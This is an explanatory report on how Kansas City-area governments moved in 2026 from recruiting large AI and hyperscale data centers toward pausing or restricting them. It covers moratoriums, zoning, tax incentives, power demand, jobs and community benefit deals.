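# Kansas City's turn from recruiting data centers to slowing them, 2026

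## What changed in November 2026, and who decides on data centers in Kansas City

The Kansas City metropolitan area covers 16 counties in Missouri and Kansas. In the past few years, local officials have used tax breaks to attract some very large data centers, which are buildings or campuses of servers that store and process data, including for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026, many residents turned against these projects, and the suburb of Independence voted out council members over one of them. Some of the officials who had recruited data centers also changed their minds, at least in part.

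In *KC leaders who courted data centers now want to slow them down*, a November 20 article for the news site Axios, Higginbotham (2026) describes the current positions of a development agency, a mayor and an incoming governor, which have not all shifted by the same amount.

The agency is Port KC, the Port Authority of Kansas City, Missouri, which can grant developers tax breaks. In 2025 it approved up to $10 billion in bonds for a Google campus. Its chief executive, Jon Stephens, told Axios that Port KC isn't "currently considering any data center projects" and supports "a measured approach." Port KC could still take up a new application at its next meeting without contradicting him, and the Google deal still stands. Projects can also drop off the agenda because applicants withdraw. Ledonne reports in *Northland AI data center withdraws bond application with Port KC* that the AI company Lambda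 withdrew its request for bonds.

Quinton Lucas, the mayor of Kansas City, Missouri, wants the city to go further and pause all new large data centers while it does "a good deal more research and community engagement." About a year earlier, when the television station KSHB asked him whether residents should expect more of the largest kind, he replied that "the answer may be yes."

Cindy Holscher, the governor-elect of Kansas, is a state senator from Overland Park. She voted for the state's sales tax break for data centers but now regrets the vote and supports a temporary ban. She does not take office until January 2027.

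None of these statements changed a law.

### Whether Kansas City has a pause

Kansas City, Missouri, does not appear to have a citywide pause on data centers. As of December 5, 2026, there is no sign in local news coverage that an ordinance to carry out the mayor's request has been introduced or passed, though a recent filing could have been missed.

The nearest thing to a citywide measure was a much milder proposal in August. Ordinance 260638 would have set up a 13-member task force to study data centers and recommend policy over two years. Activists who wanted a ban opposed it as a delay, according to *Activists Oppose Task Force & Demand Kansas City Data Center Ban* (2026), on the local blog Tony's Kansas City. Days later the climate group Sunrise Movement KC announced that the ordinance had come off the agenda and gone to legal review, in a post quoted in the blog's *Kansas City Data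 Center Task Force Delay* (2026). The group thought the ordinance was unlikely to return.

On January 15, 2026, the council approved a five-year moratorium, introduced by Lucas, on permits, licenses and zoning approvals for detention facilities that the city does not own or operate, according to the City of Kansas City's *Kansas City Passes Moratorium on Non-Municipal Detention Facilities* (2026). On the same day, the council tightened the zoning rules for data centers but chose not to pause them.

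The council has since rejected one proposed data center, a decision that applied only to that site. On November 12, it voted unanimously against a 20-story data center that would have replaced a historic building near downtown, as Keegan (2026) reported in *Kansas City denies downtown data center*.

Some of the city's neighbors do have pauses on data centers. The Jackson County Legislature voted on June 22 to stop processing data center applications for 180 days, according to Kaut (2026), *Jackson County Legislature approves 180-day moratorium*. Counted from the vote, that pause ends on December 19 unless legislators extend it. Independence adopted a 180-day pause over the summer.

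### Data centers and their demand for power

Kansas City, Missouri, has about 30 data centers in operation, according to Construction Owners' *Kansas City Tightens Zoning Rules for Data Centers* (2026). Most attract little notice. The dispute is mainly over hyperscale data centers, which companies usually build for a single technology firm and which can draw as much power as a town or city.

AI increases that demand. Training a model requires thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterward keeps more chips running around the clock. Each can draw several times as much power as an ordinary server processor. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so the building needs still more power, and often water, for cooling.

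Engineers measure electricity demand in megawatts (MW), and 1,000 MW make one gigawatt (GW). US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Data Centers* (2026). That is an average draw of about 20 GW.

The Golden Plains Technology Park is an 882-acre data center site north of Kansas City. *Data Overload* (Boone, 2026), an article in the Kansas City business magazine Ingram's, put it at 750 megawatts. The public utility that serves Kansas City, Kansas, has a peak load of around 500 megawatts, so this one site could need about 50% more power than all of that utility's customers use at peak.

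### Pauses, bans, zoning rules and refused subsidies

People in this debate often say "ban" when they mean something weaker, so the terms need some care.

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary legal halt to accepting or approving new projects. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) describes the usual kind as a "study period" of 45 days to one year, during which planning commissions write rules on matters such as noise, setbacks and who pays for grid improvements. Some proposals are longer, such as the three-year moratorium New York legislators introduced. The City of Independence tells residents that its pause is not a ban and that the council may extend it. Moratoriums usually exempt projects already in progress. Independence exempted earlier applications, including the one for the AI company Nebius's campus, which had started the local dispute.

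A ban is a prohibition with no end date. Holscher's "temporary ban" is therefore a pause.

A zoning rule stays in force indefinitely but prohibits much less. It sets out where a data center may go and who has to approve it. Until January 2026, developers could build data centers in most of Kansas City, Missouri, "by right," meaning a project that met the zoning rules needed no discretionary approval. Large data centers now need a council vote, though the council can still approve every one.

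Refusing a subsidy withholds public money but doesn't affect permission to build. A developer with the right zoning can still build and pay full property tax, though some projects may not be worth building at that rate. KCUR, the local public radio station, reported in *Independence may give tax breaks to a massive AI data center* (2026) that opponents in Independence were counting on this early in 2026, when they tried to stop the Nebius campus by blocking its tax incentives after crews had begun clearing the ground.

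### Who holds which power

Two cities named Kansas City lie on opposite sides of the state line, with separate governments, tax laws and regulators. Lucas governs only the larger one, in Missouri, and Port KC is an agency of that city.

| Decision | Missouri side | Kansas side |
|---|---|---|
| Where a data center may be built | City councils; county legislatures for land outside city limits | City and county governments |
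| Property tax breaks | Port KC and city governments | City and county governments |
| Sales tax breaks | Missouri legislature | Kansas legislature |
| Rates charged by Evergy, the main electric utility | Missouri Public Service Commission | Kansas Corporation Commission |
| Rates charged by locally owned utilities | Independence Power & Light, under its city | Kansas City Board of Public Utilities |

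Land use is the most local of these powers. Much of Kansas City, Missouri, lies in Jackson County, but the county's pause applies to unincorporated land, not land inside the city. Government Technology's *County Near Kansas City Considers Data Center Zoning Change* reported this limit when the proposal was still for 120 days. Local governments in Kansas have similar powers. The Kansas Department of Commerce's *Data Center Development* (2026) lists them as zoning, conditional use permits and site plan review. The department wrote that fact sheet to rebut criticism of data centers, but this list only describes ordinary land-use law.

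A public body such as Port KC can issue incentive bonds for a private project, which lets it hold title to the property and grant an abatement, an agreement that waives part of the property tax for a set number of years. The headline figures are misleading because the developer normally repays the bonds. When Port KC approves $10 billion in bonds for Google, the public cost is the tax it waives, which is 75% of the campus's property tax for 25 years, not the $10 billion. City councils can also grant tax breaks. Liberty, a suburb northeast of Kansas City, approved about $200 million in tax breaks for the developer Metrobloks in March 2026, according to KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026).

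The state legislatures control sales tax. Missouri has exempted data centers' equipment and electricity since 2015, and Kansas has offered the largest projects 20 years of relief since 2025. By June 2026, 38 states had some such incentive, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by the Kansas Legislative Research Department. Lucas has no say over these laws. As governor, Holscher will be able to propose bills and sign or veto them, but she cannot repeal the Kansas tax break on her own. A statewide pause would probably need legislation too; in Georgia, New York and Vermont, the proposals have all been bills.

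Missouri looks less likely to act on data centers. Its legislature had not done so by mid-September, when protesters filled the state capitol to demand a construction freeze, and Governor Mike Kehoe has repeatedly promoted data centers, as Kellogg (2026) reported in *Data center protesters fill Missouri Capitol demanding a statewide construction freeze*.

State commissions in Missouri and Kansas, not local officials, separately set Evergy's electric rates and the terms on which very large customers may connect. Independence and Kansas City, Kansas, have their own utilities, so local government decides who pays in those cities.

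Because power is divided this way, nobody in the metro can stop data centers everywhere in it. Boone argued in April that a pause in Jackson County would mostly send projects to neighboring areas. Approvals elsewhere have continued. In September, with Jackson County's pause in force, the planning commission of De Soto, Kansas, backed a second hyperscale project there (Ledonne, 2026, *Second hyper-scale data center moves forward in De Soto*). These approvals do not prove Boone's prediction, since the projects might have gone ahead anyway.

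### Timeline

- 2015: Missouri exempts data centers' equipment and electricity from sales tax.
- April 2025: The Kansas legislature passes its sales tax break for the largest projects.
- July 2025: Port KC approves up to $10 billion in bonds for Google's campus, then known as Project Mica.
- August 2025: The first phase of Meta's $1 billion campus, the first hyperscale data center in Kansas City, Missouri, begins operating.
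- August 2025: Port KC approves up to $100 billion in private funding for Project Kestrel, a six-building plan near the airport, as told in Axios' *Kansas City's largest data center project gets $100B green light* (2025).
- November 2025: A lawsuit holds up a $12 billion project that local government in Kansas City, Kansas, had approved, according to KCUR's *Lawsuit delays $12 billion Kansas City, Kansas, data center after community concerns* (2025).
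- January 15, 2026: The Kansas City, Missouri, council ends by-right building of data centers.
- March 2026: Liberty approves tax breaks for Metrobloks.
- April 2026: Independence voters unseat two council members who had backed incentives for Nebius.
- April 2026: Beale Infrastructure starts building in De Soto, on a plan that has doubled in size, as Mellott (2026) reported in *De Soto's data center project doubled in size from initial designs*.
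- May 2026: Nebius breaks ground in Independence.
- June 22, 2026: Jackson County adopts its 180-day pause.
- July 2026: Independence adopts its own.
- August 5, 2026: The City Plan Commission in Kansas City, Missouri, unanimously blocks the downtown tower, according to Flores (2026), in *Kansas City officials denied a plan for downtown data center*.
- August 2026: News breaks of a one-year pause in Oak Grove, in eastern Jackson County, through Bradshaw (2026), in *Just to give us a say*.
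- September 2026: De Soto's planning commission backs the second project.
- October 2026: The Independence council votes 6-0 to require its own approval for data centers above 5 megawatts, as noted in Tony's Kansas City's *Independence Passes Data Center Crackdown* (2026).
- November 12, 2026: The Kansas City, Missouri, council rejects the downtown tower.
- November 16, 2026: Independence puts off until December a vote on a lease for another data center, Patmos, according to Ledonne (2026), in *Independence neighbors share data center frustration as city delays decision*.
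- November 20, 2026: Axios publishes the statements from Port KC and Lucas.
- Early December 2026: Leavenworth County, Kansas, approves regulations that could alter a current project, as reported by Kaminski (2026), in *Kansas livestock producers and Leavenworth County seek to rein in data center*.

### The three positions

The construction unions and Evergy, which would sell much of the power, want data center construction to continue. Chuck Caisley, Evergy's chief customer officer, told Axios that temporary bans "aren't the best tool" and that communities should ask developers for benefits such as school funding. The Greater Kansas City Building and Construction Trades Council "will oppose any moratorium," according to its business manager, Ralph Oropeza.

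Lucas favors a pause in the city, and Holscher favors one in the state of Kansas. Keegan reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican US senator from Missouri, has called for a nationwide pause, so support is not limited to one party.

KC Data Center Watchdog, an activist group about a year old, wants a permanent ban across Kansas City, Missouri. If the council won't pass one, activists want a public vote, according to a Kansas City Star column quoted in the blog post *Kansas City Data Center Ban Coming Soon* (2026).

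## The case for continuing to build

A hyperscale data center needs a large site, a lot of electricity and fiber-optic lines. In return it brings a very large private investment and hardly any new residents, so the host city gets a bigger tax base without building many more schools or roads. Officials in the Kansas City area who had empty land near big power lines saw this as a good trade.

De Soto, Kansas, a town of about 7,000 people in western Johnson County, is the clearest example. For decades it depended on the Sunflower Army Ammunition Plant, which shut down in the 1990s. Panasonic opened a battery factory on the plant's former land in 2025, and Mayor Rick Walker said in KCUR's *De Soto mayor welcomes data center growth* (2026) that the infrastructure for the factory now makes the area appealing to data center companies. City of De Soto's *Data Center Campus Project*, a page written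 to defend the town's first data center deal, also lists strong transmission lines, nearby renewable energy and a climate that helps with cooling.

Meta and Google gave similar reasons for coming. A Meta executive praised Kansas City's "robust electrical grid" and its pool of construction workers (Meta, 2025). Google's Trystine Payfer cited infrastructure, talent and willing local partners, as quoted by Keegan in *Google announces construction underway for second data center campus in Kansas City*. Companies say this about most places where they build, and neither Meta nor Google credited the tax breaks. Boone argues that the area's real advantage was how quickly projects could move in a region of many counties, often with coordinated help from utilities and development agencies.

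### The projects

Meta's campus at Golden Plains came first. In March 2022 the region's business recruiters welcomed the $800 million data center of nearly one million square feet (Phillips, 2022, *Kansas City Wins Big with New Hyperscale Data Center*). Its cost has since passed $1 billion, and the campus is now operating.

Google is building two campuses in the Northland, the part of Kansas City, Missouri, north of the Missouri River. It broke ground on a $1 billion data center near the Worlds of Fun amusement park in March 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that follows the site by satellite, reported in *Google Kansas City East* (2026) that the first of the site's four buildings was almost complete in April 2026, lacking only four cooling fans. Based on construction progress, the group projected that this building would open in August 2026 with 105 megawatts of power for its computers, and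 estimated the capital cost by then at $4 billion.

Google's other campus is Project Mica, on about 500 acres near Interstate 435 and US 169. Cranes were already on the site when Google confirmed in February 2026 that it was behind the project. Port KC's chief executive had described five buildings, to be built in phases, according to Axios' *Google confirms $10B Project Mica in KC* (2026). Google has not given a completion date, though Payfer said its data centers usually take 18 to 24 months.

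Only about $1 billion of Mica's $10 billion is for construction, and the other $9 billion is for internal systems and continuing upgrades (Axios, *Port KC approves $10B data hub funding*, 2025). This matters for the local economy because Kansas City contractors can do the construction, but the servers will probably come from elsewhere.

Project Kestrel would be larger still, with six buildings going up over 20 years on 379 acres north of the airport, on land owned by Hunt Midwest, a company belonging to the family that owns the Kansas City Chiefs, according to Axios. In Liberty, Metrobloks plans a $1.4 billion project with three buildings and 568,800 square feet. In the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Metrobloks announces plans for $1.4 billion data center in Liberty*, Governor Kehoe called the project "a powerful example" of Missouri's momentum.

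On the Kansas side, the developer Red Wolf DCD Properties wants to build six data centers with 1.8 million square feet in western Wyandotte County. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas City, Kansas, planning commission advances proposed $12.6B data center* put the site at 550 acres. The county government gave the project initial zoning approval in May 2025, but by November a protest petition and a lawsuit had stalled it.

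De Soto's council approved a $3.1 billion campus by the California developer Beale Infrastructure in August 2025, and it is now under construction. The plan still has four buildings, but their total area has grown from 1.14 million square feet to nearly 2.9 million, according to the Johnson County Post's *De Soto’s approved data center project doubles in size from initial designs* (2026). Beale expects to finish the first two in 2028 and has given no date for the others.

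A second developer, Digital Realty of Texas, bought about 1,435 acres nearby in May. In June it presented a nine-building first phase. By November the plan was for two buildings on 274 acres, costing $7.5 billion, according to The Mirror's *De Soto city council postpones step toward $7.5 billion data center campus* (2026). The planning commission had already backed the project, but on November 19 the council postponed a vote on the 150-page development agreement because members wanted more time to read it.

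### Revenue for small cities

The best argument for data centers in De Soto is revenue. The city collects a franchise fee and sales tax on electricity sold within its limits. In Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers*, Walker predicted that the Beale campus would bring in about $10 million a year from the two combined, which is more than the city's entire annual budget of $8.8 million.

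Walker expects $300 million from the deal over 25 years. That roughly matches his other figures of $10 million a year, or $250 million in total, plus $2 million a year in property tax once a 10-year abatement ends. He wants to spend some of the money on a $30 million to $40 million community center, which he says won't happen without the data center. After the project grew, a Beale spokesperson gave the Johnson County Post larger figures: $163 million for the city and $78 million for the school district, plus $250 million in sales tax and franchise fees.

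These forecasts come from a mayor and a developer who both want the project. They also depend on how much power the campus uses, so a half-empty campus would pay much less. But even half of Walker's forecast, $5 million a year, would be twice what De Soto collected in property tax in 2025.

Greg Kindle, who leads the Wyandotte Economic Development Council, made a similar case for Red Wolf. He told KCUR that General Motors pays about $3.5 million a year in property tax on four million square feet, while one of Red Wolf's buildings would pay $2.4 million on 330,000. Per square foot, the data center would pay about eight times as much. The site is in the Piper School District, which is growing quickly and needs the money.

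Altoona, Iowa, a suburb of Des Moines, landed a Meta data center campus in 2013 and is 13 years into a 20-year tax abatement. Mayor Dean O'Connor told Straight Arrow that the city got a big tax base "with really very little strain on your services." He has no regrets and keeps asking Meta to build more. One mayor's opinion is weak evidence, particularly when he has supported the project since he was on the council, but he is describing buildings that have been running for years.

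Supporters also compare data centers with other possible uses for the land. De Soto had planned about eight million square feet of warehouses and light manufacturing on the Beale site. Even the enlarged campus has little more than a third of that floor space, and it would draw far fewer trucks.

Supporters also say the fear of heavy water use is out of date. Beale plans a closed-loop system, which circulates the same liquid for up to ten years, and says its daily water use will be similar to a restaurant's. Digital Realty's two buildings would use an average of 5,000 gallons a day, plus an estimated 20,000 for landscaping. However, closed-loop cooling generally takes more electricity.

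### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Ralph Oropeza told Higginbotham that his building trades council opposes any moratorium because pauses mean fewer apprenticeships. Apprentices learn mostly through several years of paid work, so a union can train only as many as its contractors have jobs for. A series of large projects lets apprentices finish their training without long gaps.

A pause wouldn't end the work already under way, and Google and Beale have years of building ahead. The loss of work would come later, when those projects wind down and fewer may replace them. A six-month pause might have little effect, but a three-year pause could deprive some apprentices of most of their training.

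Building data centers creates many construction jobs. Meta had an average of 1,500 skilled trade workers on site at the peak, more than the 1,300 forecast in 2022. There are far fewer permanent jobs, according to company figures for the De Soto projects collected in *At what cost and at what benefit?* (Schoenig, 2026).

| Project | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Kansas City, Missouri | 1,500 on average at peak | More than 100 | Meta |
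| Beale, De Soto | More than 800 | At least 50, more in later phases | Schoenig |
| Digital Realty, De Soto | More than 2,500 | About 250 | Schoenig |
| Red Wolf, Wyandotte County | No figure | 40 to 60, possibly 100 | KCUR |
| Metrobloks, Liberty | No figure | 30 | Missouri Department of Economic Development |

All of these figures are promises except Meta's for construction. Digital Realty's are from August and may be outdated, because the company has since changed its plans. The City of De Soto is more optimistic than Beale about the Beale campus, expecting more than 100 permanent employees, about 30 per building, with a total payroll of $12 million.

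Opponents say data centers create very few jobs for the money, and they are right about direct jobs. Metrobloks would invest about $47 million for each permanent job. De Soto resident Sara VanDeCreek told Schoenig that companies talk a lot about jobs, but once a data center is operating "there aren't as many."

Some supporters accept this, and Walker even considers it an advantage, because Panasonic expects to employ 3,000 to 4,000 people in De Soto and a second big employer would have to compete for the same workers. Kindle emphasizes the quality of the jobs, with technical positions paying around $100,000 a year.

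Others argue, with some evidence, that the direct count misses jobs at suppliers and nearby businesses. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, found in a May report that counties with major data centers had gained 2,000 to 4,000 private-sector jobs six years after the centers were built, according to Straight Arrow. Brookings also found that simple estimates, which ignore how fast a county was already growing, exaggerate the effect threefold. So a data center probably adds more local jobs than it employs directly, but far fewer than its promoters claim. The gain in Kansas City may also fall below the Brookings range if the counties in that study had bigger clusters of data centers.

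### Asking developers for more

Chuck Caisley proposes that communities bargain with developers for benefits such as school funding instead of imposing a pause. He told Higginbotham that Evergy has more than 200 data center applications waiting, so he has an obvious interest in avoiding one. Whatever his motives, a good agreement might bring in money for schools, which a pause would not.

People often call such a deal a community benefits agreement. The developer promises money or services beyond its ordinary taxes, and in return the community or its government supports the project. Terms can include payments to schools, local hiring, public works and limits on noise.

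Kansas City's own record is not very impressive. For Project Mica, Google agreed to pay $1.5 million upfront to the Smithville School District and $250,000 upfront to the Northland Career Center. The $1.75 million total is less than two cents for every $100 invested in a campus that could cost $10 billion. Meta says it has given more than $1 million to schools and nonprofits in the area.

De Soto has done better. Beale must pay for all the water, sewer and road improvements its campus requires. It has also promised to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to use local contractors, though this wording would be hard to enforce. Digital Realty has offered to fund a new industrial wastewater plant and more than $300 million of improvements to Evergy's lines and substations, according to the Johnson County Post's *De Soto could get a second data center* (2026).

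Digital Realty has also offered De Soto households up to $1,000 a year each in credits toward property taxes and utility bills, for ten years from 2027. The company puts the total at $20 million, enough to give 2,000 households the full amount. As a share of the investment in each project, this offer alone is about 15 times as large as Google's payments for Mica. The city attorney, Patrick Reavey, told the council that "from an economic and legal perspective, this is a fantastic project."

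The commitments reported in June did not include the household credits, although residents were already filling council meetings to oppose the project. That opposition probably influenced the offer. If so, Caisley's choice between bargaining and stopping is partly false, because a developer has less reason to make a generous offer to a city that cannot refuse the project.

De Soto has limited power to reject Digital Realty's project. The land already has the right zoning, so the site plan needed no public hearing and would not normally go to the council. The council's leverage comes mostly from the tax incentives the company wants, which need council approval.

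### Why Gardner and Edgerton declined to pause

Gardner and Edgerton, neighboring cities in southern Johnson County, each considered a six-month moratorium in June 2026 and rejected it, for different reasons.

On June 1, Gardner Councilmember Kelly Johnson moved to adopt a pause on data centers, but nobody seconded the motion and it died without a vote. Beale had already withdrawn its proposal for a 300-acre data center there after residents objected, and no application was pending. Council Vice President Kacy Deaton saw no benefit in a pause because staff were already researching data centers. She also doubted that much more research was worth paying for if no developer ever applied again, according to the Johnson County Post's *As data centers eye southern JoCo, push for Gardner moratorium fizzles*.

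Council President Mark Baldwin thought the public had heard only the negatives because Beale left before the city could negotiate an agreement. He said the city had ruled out water cooling before Beale "even walked in the door." He and another council member said local businesses were now worried that Gardner looked hostile to development in general.

Johnson wanted time to find neutral research. Almost everything she had read came from a supporter or an opponent of data centers.

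Deaton's argument is reasonable up to a point. A city can study a subject without stopping applications, and she said Gardner could still demand more from any developer. But Gardner's code had no rules specifically for data centers. The city would have strong leverage over a developer that needed rezoning or wanted incentives, but much less over one that needed neither, which is roughly what happened next door.

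DAMAC Digital, a Dubai company, wanted to turn a warehouse of nearly 400,000 square feet in Edgerton into an $860 million data center. On June 9 the planning commission voted 3-2 to deny the application. The stated problem was that Edgerton requires underground fuel tanks, and Commissioner Adam Draskovich said nothing in the plans showed that the tanks for the backup generators would be underground. DAMAC agreed during a short recess to put them there, but Draskovich had already made his motion and the commission had to vote on it, according to the Johnson County Post's *Edgerton denies Logistics Park data center proposal, as city weighs broader moratorium* (2026).

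Two days later the council voted 3-2 against a moratorium, without discussion. James Oltman, president of the development group Elevate Edgerton, had told members that a pause would create uncertainty for owners and businesses that had relied on the city's existing plans. "Uncertainty is one of the greatest deterrents to investment," he said, as quoted in the Johnson County Post's *Johnson County residents wanted pause on data centers*. Boone thinks developers can tolerate a short pause with a clear purpose and end date, but that an open-ended one would scare them off.

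On July 16 the council unanimously overrode the planning commission and approved DAMAC's final plans. Two of the five council members had supported the moratorium a month earlier. The case for approval was mainly legal. DAMAC's representative, Charles Renner, said that the tanks would be underground and that a plan that follows the code should pass (KCUR, *Edgerton approves data center over planning commission’s rejection and residents’ objections*, 2026). The city attorney had warned the planning commission that denying a project that met the code would invite a lawsuit.

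This is a strong argument for approving DAMAC's plans, but it has little bearing on whether Edgerton should want data centers. A council could accept it and still change the code for the next applicant. A moratorium in June would not have applied to DAMAC, since Mayor Don Roberts had said the existing application would stand.

The project still needed approval of its final plat, the map that fixes the property's boundaries. Residents have petitioned for a public vote. The city sued two of them over the petition, but on September 3 a judge dismissed the suit under a Kansas law that protects public participation, according to the Johnson County Post's *Judge dismisses Edgerton’s lawsuit against residents who filed anti-data center petition* (2026).

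### Developers without a tenant

Meta and Google are building data centers for themselves. Other developers build, or at least get the zoning, before looking for a technology company to move in. Critics call these developers "flippers," after people who buy houses to resell them.

Red Wolf is the main local example of a speculative project. By November 2025 it had not named a tenant. Its listed headquarters was a residential address in New York, and it had proposed two data centers in Georgia but had not built either. Kasia Tarczynska, who studies data center subsidies at the watchdog group Good Jobs First, warned, according to KCUR, that a speculative project with no tenant can leave a community with a huge empty building.

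Not knowing the tenant also creates practical problems. Kindle said the tenant would determine how much water the site needed, so the county had to consider the zoning without a firm figure.

The way Red Wolf sought approval made matters worse. Neighbors filed protest petitions against both halves of the site, so each half would need a supermajority. Eight people then withdrew their signatures from the southern petition, just enough to remove the requirement there. According to community organizer Steve Sessions, they did so in a letter notarized by Red Wolf's law firm. The northern half still needed a supermajority, and a 7-3 vote in July 2025 fell short. A landowner and a farm company sued over the approval, and in October a judge let their case over the southern half proceed.

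Supporters can reply that a city has ways to hold a developer to its promises. De Soto's agreement with Beale lets the city cancel the company's incentives if it invests less than $700 million within seven years. Each phase also needs a separate hearing and council vote before it gets its tax breaks. Sessions, who has objected to Red Wolf, said in 2025 that De Soto's project "was handled very well." Ty Gorman of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, suggested that Wyandotte County could require Red Wolf to sell to a company like Google that would invest in clean energy.

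De Soto's protections are weaker on who the tenants will be. The city said a single large US technology company would occupy the Beale campus and would be named at the groundbreaking in early 2026. The Johnson County Post's July report on the construction named only Beale. Digital Realty, which has more than 20 years in the business, was still "in discussions" with a cloud company in June. If either campus stood empty, De Soto would owe nothing for the construction, but it would lose most of the electricity revenue that made the deal attractive.

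## The case for a pause and the case for a ban

When Port KC approved Google's bonds in July 2025, Kansas City, Missouri, had no zoning rules written for data centers the size of Google's. Planners had published draft rules the month before for "large format uses," mainly warehouses and data centers, which the city called "a relatively new type of development." Port KC also backed Project Kestrel before the council adopted new rules in January 2026.

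This sequence is the best argument for a pause. A city that keeps taking applications while it writes new rules has to judge the newest and largest projects under its old rules. At a committee hearing in December 2025, lead city planner Jennifer Reinhardt said the zoning code "currently does not address this type of development" and that staff were evaluating each case separately, Ledonne reports in *DATA, DOLLARS AND DEMAND*.

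The argument has lost some force in Kansas City since then, because the city now has rules. Lucas says the city needs research, but the council ordered some of that too. On the day it tightened the zoning code, it directed the city manager to evaluate how data centers affect the environment, water and electricity rates, and economic growth, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported. Ten months later the mayor still wanted much more research, so the evaluation was presumably unfinished or had not answered his questions.

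A study could answer some of these questions fairly quickly. Ledonne's series describes data centers using millions of gallons of water a day, while the developers in De Soto promise a small fraction of that. Both can be true because water use depends on the cooling system, and the city could find out which system each applicant plans to use. Staff from the city's Economic Development Council and its water utility, KC Water, have said Kansas City has enough infrastructure to meet the extra demand for water and energy. Residents who don't trust those assurances would want someone else to check them.

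Electricity is harder for the city to address. Under the January rules, a large project needs a will-serve letter from Evergy, a written statement that the utility has the capacity and intent to supply it. The letter doesn't cover how the project would affect other customers' bills. The city doesn't set Evergy's rates, so if a study predicted higher bills, the council could do little except refuse projects.

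A pause would give every applicant the same answer, and residents wouldn't have to organize against one project after another while the research went on. It wouldn't give the council any new power to refuse projects, because large data centers now need a council vote.

### How Lucas, Stephens and Holscher changed position

| Official | Earlier | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinton Lucas, mayor of Kansas City, Missouri | December 2025: says "the answer may be yes" when asked about more hyperscale data centers. August 2026: opposes overriding the rejection of the downtown tower | Wants to pause all new large data centers |
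| Jon Stephens, chief executive of Port KC | July and August 2025: his agency approves bonds for Google and funding for Project Kestrel | Says Port KC is not considering any data centers |
| Cindy Holscher, governor-elect of Kansas | April 2025: the legislature passes a sales tax break with her vote. By mid-September 2026: regrets the vote | Supports a temporary ban |

Lucas was already hedging in December. "The question for us is what does it look like in the future?" he said, and he told Ledonne that the city needed to talk about energy rates because people's utility bills were high enough. Hundreds of residents had spent the previous few weeks asking him to delay data center development, but he wanted the zoning update to pass. His worry about bills therefore predates his support for a delay, which he came around to over the next eleven months.

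Lucas's August statement on social media was narrower. He wrote that a council reversal "would not have my support," Flores reported, but he was referring to a single building in a historic neighborhood. A mayor can take that position and still welcome a campus in the Northland.

Stephens gave a different reason. In the statement Higginbotham quoted, he called public opinion "very important" and cited no finding about power, water or land. This makes Port KC's change the easiest of the three to reverse, because an agency that stops over public objections can start again once the public loses interest.

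Holscher is the only one of the three who has said she regrets a past decision. She said so while still running for governor, when opposing data centers may have been good politics, but she kept the position after she won. Her two complaints need different remedies, because Kansas could repeal the sales tax break without stopping construction, or halt construction and keep the tax break for later.

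News From The States, a site that covers state governments, reported in August that two other Kansas lawmakers, Mosley and Simmons, supported temporary moratoriums. They wanted to give the legislature time to consider issues such as government transparency and making data center operators pay for their environmental costs. "If the demand is really so high, we can wait a year," Simmons said.

Evergy's waiting list of more than 200 applications gives this argument some support. But demand for any particular site in Kansas can still be weak when overall demand for data centers is strong. A company that needs power in 2028 may take the next site on its list, and the state might not find out what it had lost until the year was over.

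### Jackson County, the Kansas coalition and Hawley

Sean Smith, vice chair of the Jackson County Legislature, proposed a 120-day halt in the spring of 2026. His ordinance cited the "rapid emergence and expansion of data center developments" and concerns about land use, infrastructure, the environment and public safety, according to Government Technology. Smith wanted to use the time to update the county's permanent land-use guidelines, possibly with stricter conditions and more public notice for large technology facilities.

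The ordinance also cited "widespread community opposition," which is an odd reason for a temporary measure. A county can write a noise limit in four months, but if people oppose data centers of any kind, they will probably still oppose them afterward.

Manny Abarca, the legislature's chairman, described the 180-day version that passed in June as "pressing pause—not stopping progress," in a news release quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Amid Outrage* (2026). He said people at a town hall in Independence had made clear they wanted a hearing before officials made decisions of this size. During the pause, the county would evaluate the long-term effects of data centers on neighborhoods, utilities and public safety.

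The added 60 days probably helped. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to restrict data center growth, recommends at least 180 days in its guide *Local Interventions* so that officials have time to notify and involve residents. But in early October, with more than half of the pause gone, Jackson County legislators were still gathering residents' views at a public forum (Gamboa, 2026, *Jackson County legislators push to establish new data center guardrails*). That left about 11 weeks to turn those views into law.

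A coalition of Kansas environmental and clean energy advocates wants a pause with no set length. In a September statement published by the Sierra Club (2026), it called on state, county and municipal officials to stop new projects of 75 megawatts or more until they put "significant guardrails" in place for transparency, local control and oversight. The threshold would exempt most ordinary data centers. If the legislature never agrees on guardrails, the pause would never end, and landowners would have trouble distinguishing it from a ban.

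Senator Josh Hawley has called for a nationwide moratorium, Keegan reported on the day the council rejected the downtown tower. A national moratorium would keep developers from avoiding local pauses by moving to the next county. It would also apply to De Soto, whose mayor is counting on the revenue, and would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

Hawley also disagrees with Governor Kehoe, a fellow Republican who promotes data centers. Only one bill on data centers reached a hearing in the Missouri House the previous year, according to Kellogg.

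### The Data Center Transparency Task Force

Nathan Willett, a Kansas City council member, had been pushing for tighter rules since at least the summer of 2025. That July he favored creating an industrial designation for data centers, according to *This Week at City Hall* (2025), a University of Missouri-Kansas City digest of council business. The January ordinance reclassified them as industrial. At the December hearing, Willett complained that a Wendy's in his part of town had brought him more public engagement than a billion-dollar data center.

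His next proposal was Ordinance 260638, the plan for a two-year task force. According to UMKC (2026), its mandate covered transparency, protection for utility customers, coordination of new regulations, workforce development, community benefits, city revenue and public engagement.

Parts of this mandate assume that data centers will keep coming. For example, guidelines for the benefits a developer should offer would be unnecessary if the city no longer allowed data centers. The ordinance's title also doesn't mention a halt to applications, so the council could have kept approving projects throughout the two years.

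The Neighborhood Planning and Development Committee had the ordinance on its agenda for July 21, but the chair, Ryana Parks-Shaw, postponed it until August 11 without any presentation or testimony. At the same meeting, the committee backed a pause of up to 14 months on sales of city-owned property in the 18th and Vine District, the city's historic jazz neighborhood. Staff would have to produce three draft plans during that pause and a final plan at the end.

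A data center pause could use this design, with a fixed length and a document due on the last day. The comparison is limited, because a city has far more freedom to keep its own land than to restrict what private owners build on theirs.

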